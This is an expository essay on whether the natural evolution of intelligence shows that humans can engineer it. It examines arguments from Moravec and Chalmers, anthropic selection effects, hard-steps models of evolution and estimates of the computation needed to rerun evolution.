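# If intelligence evolved naturally, can humans engineer it?

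## The step from evolved intelligence to engineered intelligence

The evolutionary argument in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) is that evolution produced human-level intelligence from ordinary matter without foresight, so human engineers can produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) made the case in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* by comparing thinking machines with aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set it out in numbered premises in *The Singularity*, and writers on the risks of AI rely on it today. Many people who accept the argument also think engineers will probably succeed soon.

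Defenders of the opposing argument agree that intelligence is natural but deny that three things follow from this: that humans can engineer it, that anyone can identify the traits a builder would have to optimise, and that success is near, given what people know about how living things think.

### What the words mean

Naturalism is the view that minds are wholly part of the physical world and arose by natural processes. Most people on both sides of this dispute hold it.

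The term "strong AI" is misleading because it names two different claims. The strong AI claim is that humans can build, and on many versions will soon build, a machine with human-level general intelligence. The philosopher John Searle used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, which he attacked in 1980. He argued that running a program is not enough for a mind, but he had no objection to thinking machines as such. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, quote him as holding that only a machine could think, meaning brains and anything with the same causal powers. Someone can therefore accept the strong AI claim but reject Searle's strong AI, by holding that the machine would do everything a person does without having a mind. Someone can also accept Searle's strong AI but reject the strong AI claim, by holding that the right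 program would be a mind but nobody will ever find it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, use nearly this standard, but note that a machine is unlikely to be at human level in every field, since software already outperformed people in many fields at the time. Chalmers requires only that a system be at least as intelligent as an average human, and measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This lets him set aside Searle's objection, because a system without a mind could still meet his standard.

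Intelligence is engineerable if humans could produce it on purpose, with resources they could have, through explicit design, training or artificial evolution. In explicit design, people write the program that does the thinking. In training, they write a learning procedure, feed it data, and let it adjust the numbers inside an artificial neural network until the outputs improve. In artificial evolution, they set up a population of programs, vary them, and keep the better ones. The argument that people understand intelligence too poorly to write a program for it applies only to explicit design. Chalmers doubts that direct programming will be the successful route, but he leaves open training, artificial evolution and brain emulation, which is a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour.

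### Three versions of the inference

Moravec was writing at Stanford when, by his own estimate, computers were up to a million times too slow to match a human nervous system at seeing or hearing. He pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and that people then surpassed biological flight within a few decades. He argued that intelligent animals should give us the same confidence about intelligent machines. His argument rests on the general principle that if something evolved, designing an equally good version is not impossibly difficult. He also said that a device too hard for human technology to build should not appear in nature. This is the contrapositive of the principle, so it adds no support, and the principle needs support from elsewhere.

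He supports this by describing evolution and technology as searches that try many possibilities, keep the best and combine the successes. The number of trials needed to find the best assembly in one go grows exponentially with the number of parts. Working in stages takes far fewer trials, because the number grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and roughly linearly with the number of stages. With thirty parts and two options for each, a single search has about a billion combinations, while three stages of ten parts have 3 × 1,024, or about three thousand. Evolution worked in stages, with cells before organs and organs before animals, and engineers can too.

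This is a decent reason to think that designing complicated things need not be hopeless, but only if every stage is worth keeping before the next one exists. The finished animal shows that one such sequence occurred under natural selection, but not that the sequence was likely, or that engineers could find it or a substitute for it.

Chalmers leaves out the aircraft and sets the argument out like this:

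1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If it did, then humans can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means artificial intelligence of at least human level. "Before long" means within centuries, a much longer period than most readers expect. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. Lacking the capacity does not count as a defeater, because otherwise the conclusion would be empty.

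The argument depends on the second premise. Chalmers argues that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so humans, who have both, should in principle be able to produce intelligence much faster. He lists several possible objections. Evolution may have had help from a superior intelligence or from processes that are not mechanical, or it may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to duplicate artificially. In response, he adds to both premises the qualification that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in divine intervention or extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

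The amendment helps the argument less than it seems to, because an enormously complex history can still be mechanical and free of miracles. A critic can accept the amended first premise, say that the history ran for billions of years through a whole biosphere, and still deny that humans can replace it with a process they have the resources to run. The opposing argument starts from this denial. Luck is also harder to dismiss than the amendment suggests, because of an observation selection effect, the bias that arises when observers can only find themselves where observers came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom built their analysis around this effect. They also noticed that the step from "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers" relies on optimism about engineers, which needs evidence from outside the argument.

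Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the shortest version of the argument on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning against building superhuman AI. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* argues that the human brain does intelligence, so intelligence is physically possible in principle, and therefore engineers can probably, eventually, invent a machine that does it too. The last step is a probable inference, not a deduction, and it sets no date. A companion page, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, adds that natural selection produced intelligence without any understanding of it, so a lack of understanding cannot be a decisive obstacle.

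### Five claims that travel as one

In ordinary discussion "it's possible" slides between at least five claims.

1. Human-level intelligence is physically possible: some arrangement of matter can have it.
2. It is computable: a step-by-step procedure could in principle deliver it, with no limit on time or memory.
3. It is tractable: the time and memory needed grow moderately, not explosively, with the size of the problem.
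4. It is achievable by humans: people could actually find and make such a system with resources they could have.
5. It is achievable soon, on some stated horizon.

The living human brain proves that intelligence is physically possible, because whatever exists is possible. No naturalist can sensibly deny this. The four other claims each need support beyond the brain's existence.

The argument for computability needs a further premise, that a step-by-step procedure can reproduce whatever brains do that matters for intelligence. This may well be true, and defenders usually support it with a principle from physics about the simulation of physical systems. But the premise concerns the laws of nature and what computers can do, and the existence of brains doesn't show whether it is true. The strong AI claim could still be true if the premise is false. Chalmers points out that an artificial system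 need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If brains use some process that no algorithm captures, engineers might be able to use it too.

Whether engineering intelligence is tractable depends on the resources needed both to run an intelligent system and to find one. A human brain runs in real time on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, which is good evidence that some kinds of hardware can run an intelligent system with few resources, though a digital imitation could need far more. The brain's existence shows only that evolution was able to find such a system, over billions of years. How much search that took, and how much of it intelligent engineers can skip, are separate questions.

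Humans need a method to engineer intelligence, and defenders of artificial evolution think they have the outline of one. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats evolution as a kind of computation that works inside computers with "the same creative force" as in living things. This idea has roots in Richard Dawkins's proposal that Darwinian selection will appear wherever there is replication, variation and selection. Variation and selection certainly run on computers, but it is less clear that they have the same creative force there. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report by people who favour the approach, calls it promising because nobody would need a complete picture of how to build a general intelligence. Yet it also concedes that researchers do not sufficiently understand which features of biological evolution gave it its advantages, or how to put those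 features into an algorithm. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), also sympathetic, describes human-like intelligence as neither simple to design directly nor something that evolution arrives at repeatedly. These remarks do not show that the method fails, but they leave it unproven.

Predicting that humans will engineer intelligence soon requires estimates of how fast the relevant abilities are growing and how far there is to go. The existence of brains cannot provide these estimates, since brains were as good a proof of possibility in 1900 as they are now. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which bears the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, contains an early objection of this kind. It shares the general optimism, and even expresses the view that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if people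 programmed them well enough. But it expresses doubt that the ideas then current in AI would suffice, even with a billion times the processing power. Arguments about timing usually take this form, with both sides agreeing that engineered intelligence is possible but disagreeing about what is missing.

### What the opposing argument denies

The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI practitioner Jobst Landgrebe have given the longest defence of the view that humans cannot engineer intelligence. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call AGI mathematically impossible on the grounds that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system. They do not claim that the system's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They do call processes that cannot be modelled "not computable", but in a sense that depends on what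 modellers can obtain. Their argument is therefore about what humans can achieve. Their earlier paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021), allows that suitable methods may come if mathematics and physics change fundamentally. This position is very pessimistic about existing science, but it is weaker than the claim that engineering intelligence is impossible in principle.

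The claim that no one can identify the traits to be optimised also casts doubt on whether humans can engineer intelligence, because training and artificial evolution need something to score. According to *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, a species' survival needs both shape its intelligence and provide the proper measure of it. Artificial systems have no such needs, so their builders would have to supply an equivalent, which they cannot do at present. *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020) adds that the concept of intelligence lacks a unified theoretical basis even within the study of human cognition and AI. Those who think humans can engineer intelligence can reply that it evolved through selection for survival and reproduction, without anyone identifying the traits. The reply is fair, but a builder who relies on it must still say what will play the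 part of survival and reproduction for a machine.

A person can deny that engineered intelligence is near and still accept that it is possible. The physicist David Deutsch takes this position. According to the Long Now Foundation, he holds that brains are computational, but that the human brain evolved a universal capacity for reasoning that nobody has yet explained and that engineers cannot build without a theory of it. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a doubt from biology that may extend beyond timing. Living things develop from egg to embryo to adult, and it is unclear whether artificial agents that skip development can realistically become as complex as natural ones.

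None of these writers makes all three denials as independent claims. The opposing argument combines claims from different writers, some of which conflict. For example, Deutsch thinks that a good enough theory would let people program a general intelligence, while Landgrebe and Smith think that no model of the required kind is available at all. Landgrebe and Smith come closest to the whole position in their 2021 paper. They deny that people can engineer an intelligent agent, even one at the level of a bee, and that anyone can produce the records of reward that such an agent would have to learn from. If they are right, it follows trivially that success is not near, but they give readers who are unconvinced by the impossibility argument no separate reason to expect a long wait.

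None of the three denials claims that engineering intelligence is physically impossible, so it is a mistake to accuse these critics of believing in souls. Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as a version of strict materialism. Bishop and Nasuto defend what they call non-computational physicalism, the view that consciousness depends on a system's physical organisation and metabolism rather than on abstract computation, and that an artificial system might in principle have it. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture, but he still treats it as a mechanical system, as Chalmers observes. *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, an essay on William Dembski's website, does argue that the human mind is not a mechanical device, but it is not typical of the critics. Supporters of the evolutionary argument are not all firm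 naturalists either. Chalmers, the philosopher who gave its best-known statement, admits to some sympathy with dualism about consciousness.

### Flight, urea and the living cell

Defenders can grant that "physically possible, therefore buildable" is not a valid deduction but argue that it is likely to hold, because it has held so often before. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports the last step of its argument this way. In the nineteenth century, vitalists doubted that inanimate matter could ever do what living bodies do. Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics, considered the influence of life on matter infinitely beyond any scientific inquiry yet begun. He knew very little about how bodies work, and he mistook his ignorance for a property of bodies. On this view, people who find intelligence too profound for machinery are repeating his mistake.

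The comparison is a sound warning against reasoning from "I cannot see how matter does this" to "matter cannot do this". It has much less force against someone who accepts that matter does it but says that people lack a way to get the design. Judging the bet itself requires looking at what the past successes consisted of.

Flight is the most favourable precedent for engineering something that evolved. Relatives of birds first flew about 160 million years ago, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2020), and the anatomical features involved, including feathers, had all appeared earlier, which is consistent with evolution working in stages. Birds and insects use flapping wings for lift, thrust and control at once, but aircraft designers separated the three, using a rigid wing, an engine and movable surfaces. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series on the history of technology, says people learned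 to fly by gradually discarding what they knew about birds. According to Flying, theoretical aerodynamics existed long before the aeroplane, but nobody had connected it to practical flight. Engineers therefore did not need to copy nature or fully understand it. Within decades their aircraft were faster than flying animals and carried heavier loads, though engineers have still not built an aeroplane as agile as a falcon.

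All of this favours the defenders, with two reservations. First, birds had shown throughout human history that flight was possible, but nobody could tell from their example whether success was ten years away or a thousand. Second, flight had a plain test, which was whether a machine stayed up under control, and even a hop of a few metres was recognisably a partial success. Whether intelligence has a similar test is disputed.

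In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, by ordinary chemistry. Textbooks still present the synthesis as a blow to vitalism, though If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies acknowledges in a note that some historians give it a fairly small part in vitalism's decline. Urea is a molecule of eight atoms, and Wöhler's version was chemically identical to the natural one, so nobody had to argue about whether it was really urea. The synthesis shows that living bodies contain no special kind of matter. This supports the view that engineering intelligence is physically possible, which the naturalist critics already grant, but it is almost no evidence that humans can build the organism that makes the urea.

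A living cell built from non-living parts would be a much closer parallel to the strong AI claim. Evolution produced cells without foresight, every naturalist agrees that they are chemistry, and biologists can list the components of the simplest ones in detail. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute assembled a bacterial genome of about a million DNA letters from chemically made pieces and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell ran on the new genome and divided, but its membrane, enzymes and protein-making machinery had come from a living bacterium. Other groups have been trying to assemble a cell from purified molecules alone, but in the early 2020s none had made one that could feed itself, grow and divide over many generations.

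Wöhler's synthesis of urea and the transplant of a synthetic genome were 182 years apart, though for most of that time chemists hardly doubted that synthesising life was physically possible. A defender may answer that "eventually" allows for such delays and that unfinished projects often get finished. An episode of The Engines of Our Ingenuity, made when the army's six-legged walking vehicle was still primitive, listed machines that move like animals among the things too complex to copy, and four-legged robots have since gone on sale. The record favours betting on the engineers in the long run, but it gives very uneven guidance on how long they will take, which seems to depend on how much of the natural original they can leave out.

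## What evolution's success says about the difficulty

Evolution's success should encourage engineers only if it did not take extraordinary luck. If intelligence almost never evolves on planets with life, its appearance on Earth is little evidence that people can engineer it. Shulman and Bostrom tried to work out how much the history of life can show about whether evolution needed such luck, and they started by separating two arguments that people often treat as one.

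One argument, called the argument from problem difficulty, uses evolution as a clue to how hard it is to create intelligence. It allows engineers to use any method.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
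4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.
5. So engineers will build it before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises but specifies a method. It adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. Engineers could then produce human-level intelligence by running artificial evolution, even if they had no better method.

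Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4, but premise 3 needs outside evidence about engineers, such as the record of AI research or of human problem-solving in general. If that evidence makes someone confident enough in engineers, however, they no longer need the evidence from evolution, because engineers that good could solve problems that evolution could not. The evolutionary evidence therefore matters mainly to people who are moderately confident in engineers.

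Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give a reason to accept premise 3 that is close to Chalmers's point about foresight. Evolution can only explore small changes to what already exists, but people can plan larger ones, which is how they came to have fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. If intelligent search is generally faster, then evolution's success sets an upper bound on the difficulty, and the difficulty for people should be well below it. Shulman adds that the speed-up may vary from problem to problem, and the slow progress towards a synthetic cell suggests that it can vary a great deal. The upper bound is also measured in planets and billions of years, so it doesn't by itself show that engineers could succeed with the resources they have.

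### Why the bare fact proves so little

Both arguments rely on premise 2, that intelligence was not hard for evolution. Shulman argues that we can't infer this from the fact that intelligence evolved here, because intelligent creatures will always observe a world in which intelligence evolved, however hard that was. The same inference does work for other traits, such as sonar. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, we would expect to live in a world without it, so its existence in bats and dolphins is evidence that it is not absurdly hard.

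This is the observation selection effect, and two scenarios from Shulman and Bostrom's paper show how strong it is. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains. Most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence. The observable universe contains far fewer than 10^1000 planets, so this scenario makes sense only if the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. In both scenarios, every civilisation that looks at its past will find that evolution succeeded, so that success is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve.

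Some arguments that intelligence was easy for evolution to produce don't account for this. The computer scientist Eric Baum estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth, and argued that evolution cannot have produced us by trying genomes blindly. His estimate is far smaller than the number of possible sequences for a stretch of DNA only 100 letters long, which is about 10^60. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, he counted the trials on only one planet. If evolution failed on enough other planets, the total number of trials could be enormously larger.

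### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence in cases like this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a separate numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know all this, and you then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely should you think it is that the coin landed heads?

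Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Suppose the class is everyone God created. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin fell heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, and if it fell tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, and the probability of heads rises to 100/101. This answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

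The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence favours hypotheses that imply many observers. Before you see the room number, tails is already 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two factors cancel, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

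The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Your existence therefore does not favour either scenario or support premise 2. Other traits can still be informative. If you consider it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

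SIA, by contrast, strongly supports the evolutionary argument. Non-hard Intelligence produces 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us, so it becomes 10^1000 times as likely. Even if the scientific evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by 10^24 to 1, the overall odds would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by 10^976 to 1. Among the non-hard possibilities, SIA seems to favour a middling difficulty, at which a planet like Earth produces intelligence fairly reliably after several billion years. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and if it were everywhere, we might have seen some sign of it.

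Few people will want to rest the evolutionary argument on SIA, which also implies that if you give any chance at all to the world containing infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that it does. Shulman describes the case from SIA as almost an a priori argument, because it overwhelms nearly any data. That is a serious problem here, since the evolutionary argument was supposed to draw on what happened on Earth, and with SIA its conclusion would be the same for almost any fossil record.

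More recent work has not settled the matter. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance that you would be that person out of all observers. In the coin toss, once you know you are in the first ten rooms, the first chance is the same for heads and tails, and the second is 1/10 for heads and 1/1,000 for tails. The rule agrees with SSA that heads is 100 times as likely as tails. They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the substantive conclusions if the class is large enough, but they leave the formal proof for later. They also apply the rule to the early appearance of life on Earth and find that life could still be rare.

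In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Daniel Whitmire rejects the selection effect, at least for the origin of life. He argues that we should judge the evidence as it would have looked before life arose. Earth was then indistinguishable from any other lifeless planet of its type, so the appearance of life here is informative, although it is only one data point. If this argument works for life, it should also work for intelligence. But we are looking at Earth because we evolved here, and Whitmire's procedure seems to leave this out.

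### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Evidence about how hard human intelligence was to evolve has to come from facts that the selection effect does not guarantee. The effect guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence occurred at least once in the history that led to us, but not that any of them occurred again in another branch of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, is therefore evidence that the ability is not extremely hard to evolve.

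The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number, and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

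Newer studies add to this list. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and the perception of time, reports that crows and great apes independently evolved flexible planning and memory for particular events. It also reports that cuttlefish can remember where and under what conditions they learned something, though they lack a hippocampus, which vertebrates use for this kind of memory. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, octopuses and their relatives mostly live short, solitary lives, so their intelligence seems to have evolved without the complex social life of many clever mammals and birds. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that complex thought may need and that birds and mammals evolved separately, including a region that resembles the prefrontal cortex. Crows and parrots match chimpanzees on many tasks, though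 their brains weigh 25 grams or less and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams.

All this is strong evidence against one version of Hard Intelligence, in which evolving a clever animal from the first nervous systems takes extraordinary luck. This is somewhat encouraging for engineers, because the parts of evolution most relevant to AI probably came after nervous systems did. But several qualifications apply.

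The animals may have a kind of intelligence that can't develop into general intelligence. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but nobody can turn their methods into general intelligence just by extending them. If the octopus's abilities are similarly limited, how easily they evolved is weak evidence of how easily ours could evolve. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* raises a related doubt about whether the cleverest parts of the brain are general-purpose computers that differ between species mainly in capacity. If an animal's intelligence depends on its particular body and senses, a crow and an ape that solve similar puzzles may not have evolved the same kind of intelligence.

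All these lineages could also have inherited the same piece of luck. Eyes evolved many times, but every kind of eye uses light-sensitive proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. The worm-like ancestor may likewise have had some obscure feature that was very unlikely to arise but later made large brains possible. The most obvious candidate is a central nervous system, but according to *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, some researchers have found support for the idea that central nervous systems arose separately in the group that includes vertebrates and the group that includes octopuses and insects. That would make a central nervous system look easier to evolve, but nerve cells themselves could still have been a fluke.

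The largest gap in the evidence concerns the step from these animals to humans. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, which we would expect if that step were very hard. We might also expect this if the step were easy, because the first species to get there tends to take over. Humans have already occupied the niche and caused mass extinctions, so a rival is unlikely to have time to reach the same level.

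### Five locks and one hour

The timing of evolution is also evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into the life of the Earth, while the Sun should last about 10 billion years. The two periods are surprisingly close, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if there were no time limit. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it were about the same, that would be an unexplained coincidence. But if it were much longer, intelligence would rarely evolve before its star died, and when it did, it would probably not appear early. Carter chose this last explanation and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

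*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) compares Earth's one-year orbital period with the half-lives of about 3,000 kinds of radioactive atom to show that such a coincidence would be unusual. Only 38 of the half-lives fall between a tenth of a year and ten years. This is good evidence that unrelated timescales seldom match, but it doesn't show whether the two timescales in Carter's argument are unrelated.

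Carter proposed that the long wait came from a few hard steps, transitions so unlikely that a planet would normally become uninhabitable before they happened. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated how such steps behave with an example about locks, which Shulman and Bostrom reproduce. A person has to pick five locks by trial and error, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, you could easily tell the hard locks from the easy ones by how long each took. But suppose that everyone who tries has only an hour for all five, and that you hear only about the people who succeed. They typically open the two easiest locks quickly and spend around a quarter of an hour on each of the other three, so the 100-hour lock looks just like the 1-hour lock. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would look the same, because anyone who opened it within the hour must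 have got lucky early.

The same thing happens with planets. A hard step is about equally likely to occur at any moment in the time available, so on the rare planets where all the steps occur, they fall roughly like random points scattered along a line. This is why they tend to be evenly spaced, and why the time left over at the end tends to be about as long as the gaps between them. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the formula. If there are n hard steps and a planet stays habitable for a time T, then on average step number m occurs at

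mT / (n + 1).

With a single hard step, intelligence evolves on average halfway through the habitable period, which fits Carter's figure of 10 billion years. Later estimates of the period are much shorter, because the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in one or two billion years. If humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through, four steps fit best, since they put the average date at four-fifths of the period.

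The timing also limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance of completing n hard steps by a given time grows roughly as that time raised to the power n. Among planets that complete all n steps within their habitable period, the share that do so in the first 80 per cent of it is therefore about 0.8 to the power n. For seven steps this is about 21 per cent, which matches Hanson's result. For twenty steps it is about 1 per cent, and for a hundred it is about two in ten billion. If our evolution had needed hundreds of hard steps, humans would have had to arrive very early. By similar reasoning, more than one hard step is unlikely to have happened in the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

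This is fairly good news for AI. Engineers already have computers, so they don't have to repeat many of the proposed hard steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. Shulman concludes that three main possibilities remain: intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the ancestral nervous system may have been unusually well suited to later improvement.

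However, the timing evidence limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was, as the million-year lock shows. A single step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would fit the dates as well as one that was only moderately unlikely. The evidence also would not reveal dead ends. Suppose that the first nervous system to evolve on a planet always keeps out its competitors, and that very few designs can be scaled up to human level. Most planets would then get stuck with a design that can't be, but the few that started with a scalable one would show no unusual delay. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility and add that engineers might meet similar dead ends, though people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach that has stopped working.

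### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could not think of a reason why, in that case, humans would have arrived so late. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) offers a geological reason, which is that the Earth could not have supported humans for most of its history. The atmosphere contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of that history. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably provided that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9 per cent of the Earth's existence. On this view, humans arrived late because the conditions they needed developed late, and there may have been no hard steps at all.

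Mills and colleagues also question the main evidence that particular steps were hard, which is that each seems to have happened only once. They consider five popular candidates: life itself, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. A step can happen only once, or seem to, without being improbable. Other lineages may have taken it and then died out without leaving a trace. For example, the plastids in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis come from bacteria that an ancient cell absorbed over a billion years ago, and this long looked like a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired something very similar from a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, no one would have discovered them. It is also possible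 that the first lineage to take a step filled the available space and kept the others out.

Mills and colleagues acknowledge a point in favour of the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted. Their five candidate steps are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the gaps are fairly even, as the model predicts. Hanson's reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, builds on this point. He grants that each step might have been waiting for oxygen or some other condition, but he sees no reason why such waits should be similar in length to each other and to the time life on Earth has left, unless hard steps are involved. He also thinks the lack of any visible civilisation elsewhere requires a very unlikely step somewhere, although that step could still lie ahead of us.

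Watson tries to combine the two views. He keeps the hard steps but adds long delays after them, during which the planet has to change before the next step becomes possible. If D is the total delay, the last step occurs on average at

(nT + D) / (n + 1).

The estimated number of hard steps, n, falls from 4 to about 2.7 when the model includes delays of 1.5 billion years, assuming a habitable period of 5.7 billion years and humans appearing 80 per cent of the way through it. Watson suggests that two hard steps occurred in the distant past, probably oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, and that the appearance of humans was another. He accepts that the view with no hard steps is also defensible. Telescopes may help decide between these views, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on suitable planets around other stars if there are no hard steps.

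Even a clear result from the telescopes would be weak evidence about the step that matters most for AI, the evolution of human intelligence. Watson counts humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. If air fit for humans has existed for 400 million years, lack of oxygen does not explain why humans took nearly all of that time to appear. For this period, Mills and colleagues instead argue that almost every ingredient of human intelligence also exists in other animals. They suggest that something close to human intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our own species then eliminated the rest. This is possible, but for now it looks more like a reason to doubt the last hard step than evidence that there was none.

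Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) give a different account of that last stretch in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They conjecture that there were two truly hard transitions, the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. In each case a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to appear together and stabilise each other. Genes, for example, contain the instructions for the molecules that read them. The proposal is theoretical and has not yet been tested. If it is right, human intelligence was hard to evolve, but for a reason that may matter less to engineers, because people already have languages and can supply them to a machine.

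The evidence makes premise 2 more credible than the selection effect alone would suggest, but does not establish it. The main step that could still have been very hard is the one from clever animals to humans. We have only one example of that step, and we can infer almost nothing from the dates about how hard it was.

### The cost of running evolution again

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, the amount of computing needed to repeat the process is a further problem for the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate of this amount, leaving out everything before nervous systems because an engineer with electric power does not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They counted neurons because testing each candidate takes the most computing in artificial evolution, and testing a brain plausibly means running it.

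There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. A very simple computer model of a neuron uses about 1,000 operations to simulate one second, so simulating all these neurons at natural speed would take 10^28 operations a second. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature, which would take 10^37 operations a second.

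More detailed models of neurons take far more computation to run, and more abstract ones take less. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The most powerful supercomputer at the time performed 10^16, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would bring supercomputers to about 10^31, which is only just the bottom of the range and a million times short of 10^37.

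AI developers usually report the total number of operations in a training run, not the number per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a year at 10^37 operations a second comes to roughly 3 × 10^44 operations. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report that used facts about biology to forecast AI, estimated a lower total for evolution, about 10^41. She called this the evolution anchor and treated it as a very conservative estimate of what training a transformative AI system might take. The largest published estimates for training runs in 2025 were around 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger, and 3 × 10^44 is about 600,000 trillion times larger. Later runs may well be larger, but even after another thousandfold increase, Cotra's figure would still be about 200 billion times larger.

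Nobody is close to producing intelligence by rerunning evolution at full scale, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on shortcuts. There should be many, since natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. An engineer could also test candidates with short, well-chosen tasks instead of simulating each one's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought that such shortcuts might reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and saw no good way to tell which. The gap between 5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^44 is nearly 18 orders of magnitude, so a reduction of 25 would more than close it, but a reduction of 10 would leave nearly 8.

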